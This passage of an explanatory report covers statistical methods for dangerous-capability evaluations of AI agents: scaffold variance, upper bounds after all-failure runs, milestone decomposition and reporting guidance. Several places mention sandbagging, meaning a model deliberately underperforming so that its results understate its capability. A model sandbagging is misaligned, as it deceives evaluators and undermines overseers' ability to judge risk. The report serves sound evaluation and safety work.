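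Treating the scaffolds as a random sample doesn't fix this. The standard error rises to 7 points, and the 95% interval extends to about 27%, which is above the threshold but still below scaffold 5's 36%, because the interval is for the average over all scaffolds, not for the best one. Adding fifteen scaffolds with a pass rate of 1% would lower the average to 2.75% and the standard error to less than 2 points, but scaffold 5 would be as dangerous as before. The index Φ(λ) had a similar flaw, since adding weak models raised it.

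The variance components can help estimate how far the best case is above the average. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.45 points between scaffolds and 1.6 between attempts. If the effects are normally distributed, the best of five scaffolds is on average 0.5 points better than a typical one, and the best of ten attempts is 2.5 points better than a typical one. A model that averages 3.0 could then reach about 6.0. Picking the best attempt requires recognizing it, which is easy for a working software exploit but hard for an untested laboratory protocol.

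Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that evaluators need large samples only to estimate average performance. To find out what an agent can achieve, they recommend a few long, realistic tasks in which people help it past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise argues that mean performance doesn't summarize the risk when rare outcomes can be very harmful.

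An evaluator can meet this objection within generalizability theory by fixing the scaffold and prompt at the strongest known elicitation and generalizing only over tasks and graders. In the pass/fail example, the estimate is then 36%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The average over these five scaffolds has a smaller standard error, one point, but the 36% estimates the pass rate that a misuser with scaffold 5 would get. In the running example, with the scaffold and prompt fixed, 200 tasks with one attempt each and four graders who split the marking gave a standard error of 0.20 points.

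The evaluator should choose the strongest scaffold using tasks that are not in the final test, because the highest of several observed pass rates is probably partly due to luck. Overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it, but a scaffold tuned to a few tasks may be weak on others. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 25 of the 100 tasks left for the final test, the standard error of a 36% pass rate would be 9.6 points, so using more tasks to improve elicitation makes the final estimate less precise.

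Even with this design, the strongest known scaffold may not be the strongest possible one, and the best scaffold may differ from task to task. If the task × scaffold component is large, the evaluator should also report how many tasks the model solved with at least one scaffold.

The average also matters more when a failed attempt prevents further ones. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, someone who can try 100 times unnoticed has a 63% chance of at least one success, while someone whose first failure alerts the victim has only a 1% chance. A single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would work, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget, or over many attempts, alongside the best result.

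### When every attempt fails

If a model fails all 200 attempts, ten at each of 20 tasks, the scores don't vary, so every estimated variance component is zero and so is the usual standard error. The intraclass correlation and the reliability of the task scores are both undefined, because each is zero divided by zero.

The uncertainty about the pass rate is not zero, though. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is

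1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*R-BED* (2026) calculates that 29 failures are enough to put an upper bound of just below 10% on the success rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For repeated attempts at a single question, *REIN* (2026) gives upper bounds of 31% after eight failures and 4.6% after 64.

Kaur measures how much a run of harmless responses should change someone's belief about a model's harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 harmless responses in a row reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same run reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.3.

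With repeated attempts at the same tasks, the bound also depends on the correlation within tasks, which all-failure data can't reveal. **Earlier models** can supply a value. If pass rates follow a beta distribution across tasks, the 200 failures give these bounds:

| Assumed correlation within tasks | 95% upper bound on the average pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.0% |
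| 0.75 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 13.9% |

The correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, from 0.30 to 0.77, would give bounds between 3.4% and 8.4%. Using these correlations assumes that the new model's successes would cluster on certain tasks as much as the successes of the models they tested. Evaluators can also estimate scaffold variance from earlier models, but a newer model may make much better use of tools.

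Easier tasks can show where the model starts to fail. If it passes 88%, 50% and 12% of tasks at three increasingly difficult levels, its log-odds of passing fall by about two per level, so it should pass about 2% of tasks at the next level. This assumes that the levels are evenly spaced in difficulty for the model and that harder tasks require more of the same ability. Success on easier tasks that use the same tools also shows that the tools work, so a broken scaffold is a less likely reason for the failures.

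Partial credit gives more information about each stage of a task. One method divides a task into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state before each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a 2024 evaluation in which Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Forty failures at the complete task would give an upper bound of 8.8% on the success rate, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures spread over four milestones allow a success rate of at most 8.8% at every milestone at once, so the probability of passing all four in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

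This much lower bound is valid only if the chances of success at the different milestones can be multiplied. They can't be if a single hidden condition, such as the model's decision to underperform, determines every result. The prepared states must also resemble those an agent would reach by itself, and there must be no route to the goal other than through these milestones.

Even if these assumptions hold, the risk over many attempts depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, given the same forty failures, the probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts.

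### What published guidance asks for

Most of the guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers elicitation and statistical reporting separately. The EU Code, for example, requires state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize the risks of weak elicitation and sandbagging. It separately lists large enough samples, tests of statistical power, and repeated evaluations under different conditions as ways to show that results are accurate.

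Under the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should describe their prompts, tools, scaffolds and resource limits, and report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The mean and maximum scores are usually both informative, because a single dangerous output can matter even if the average is low. Evaluators should also report results under important changes to the test, such as different tools, or explain why they have none.

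For ordinary benchmarks, the International Network recommends several trials per item and suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk, but its guidance doesn't cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results. NIST asks evaluators to use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

Published results are hard to compare with these standards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases where developers reported zero or nearly zero successes. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google's was a count of challenges, each attempted 5 to 30 times. These results give different bounds, and no bound can be calculated from a reported 0% without the number of tasks and attempts.

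### Reporting sampled, fixed and hidden facets

An evaluator who reruns a test under different conditions, as the EU Code suggests, can estimate variance components if the conditions are crossed. The report should then state how it treats each facet. For a cyberattack evaluation with one strong scaffold, it might contain the following:

| Treatment | Facets in this example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
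| Sampled | 200 tasks, four graders | How the evaluator chose them, their variance components, and the standard error or upper bound |
| Fixed | Scaffold, prompt, tools, token budget | Why these settings, which others the evaluator tried and how they scored, and which misusers they match |
| Hidden | One team wrote all the tasks; one group did all the elicitation | What might change with another team or group, and any outside evidence about how much |

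Evaluators should address sandbagging separately in their report because they can't sample it as a facet. They should list the checks they ran for it and what each could have missed. If they took a variance component from an earlier model or an assumed distribution, they should say so and show how the bound changes with other values of that component.

Suppose the model attempts each of 200 tasks once, and all four graders mark every attempt as a failure. The upper bound on its pass rate is then 1.5%. If the model was trying to succeed and the graders didn't all make the same mistake, the evaluator can claim that it passes fewer than 1.5% of tasks of this kind with this scaffold, prompt and budget. To claim that the model can't carry out cyberattacks, the evaluator also needs evidence that the tasks are easier than a real attack and that likely misusers don't have a better scaffold.
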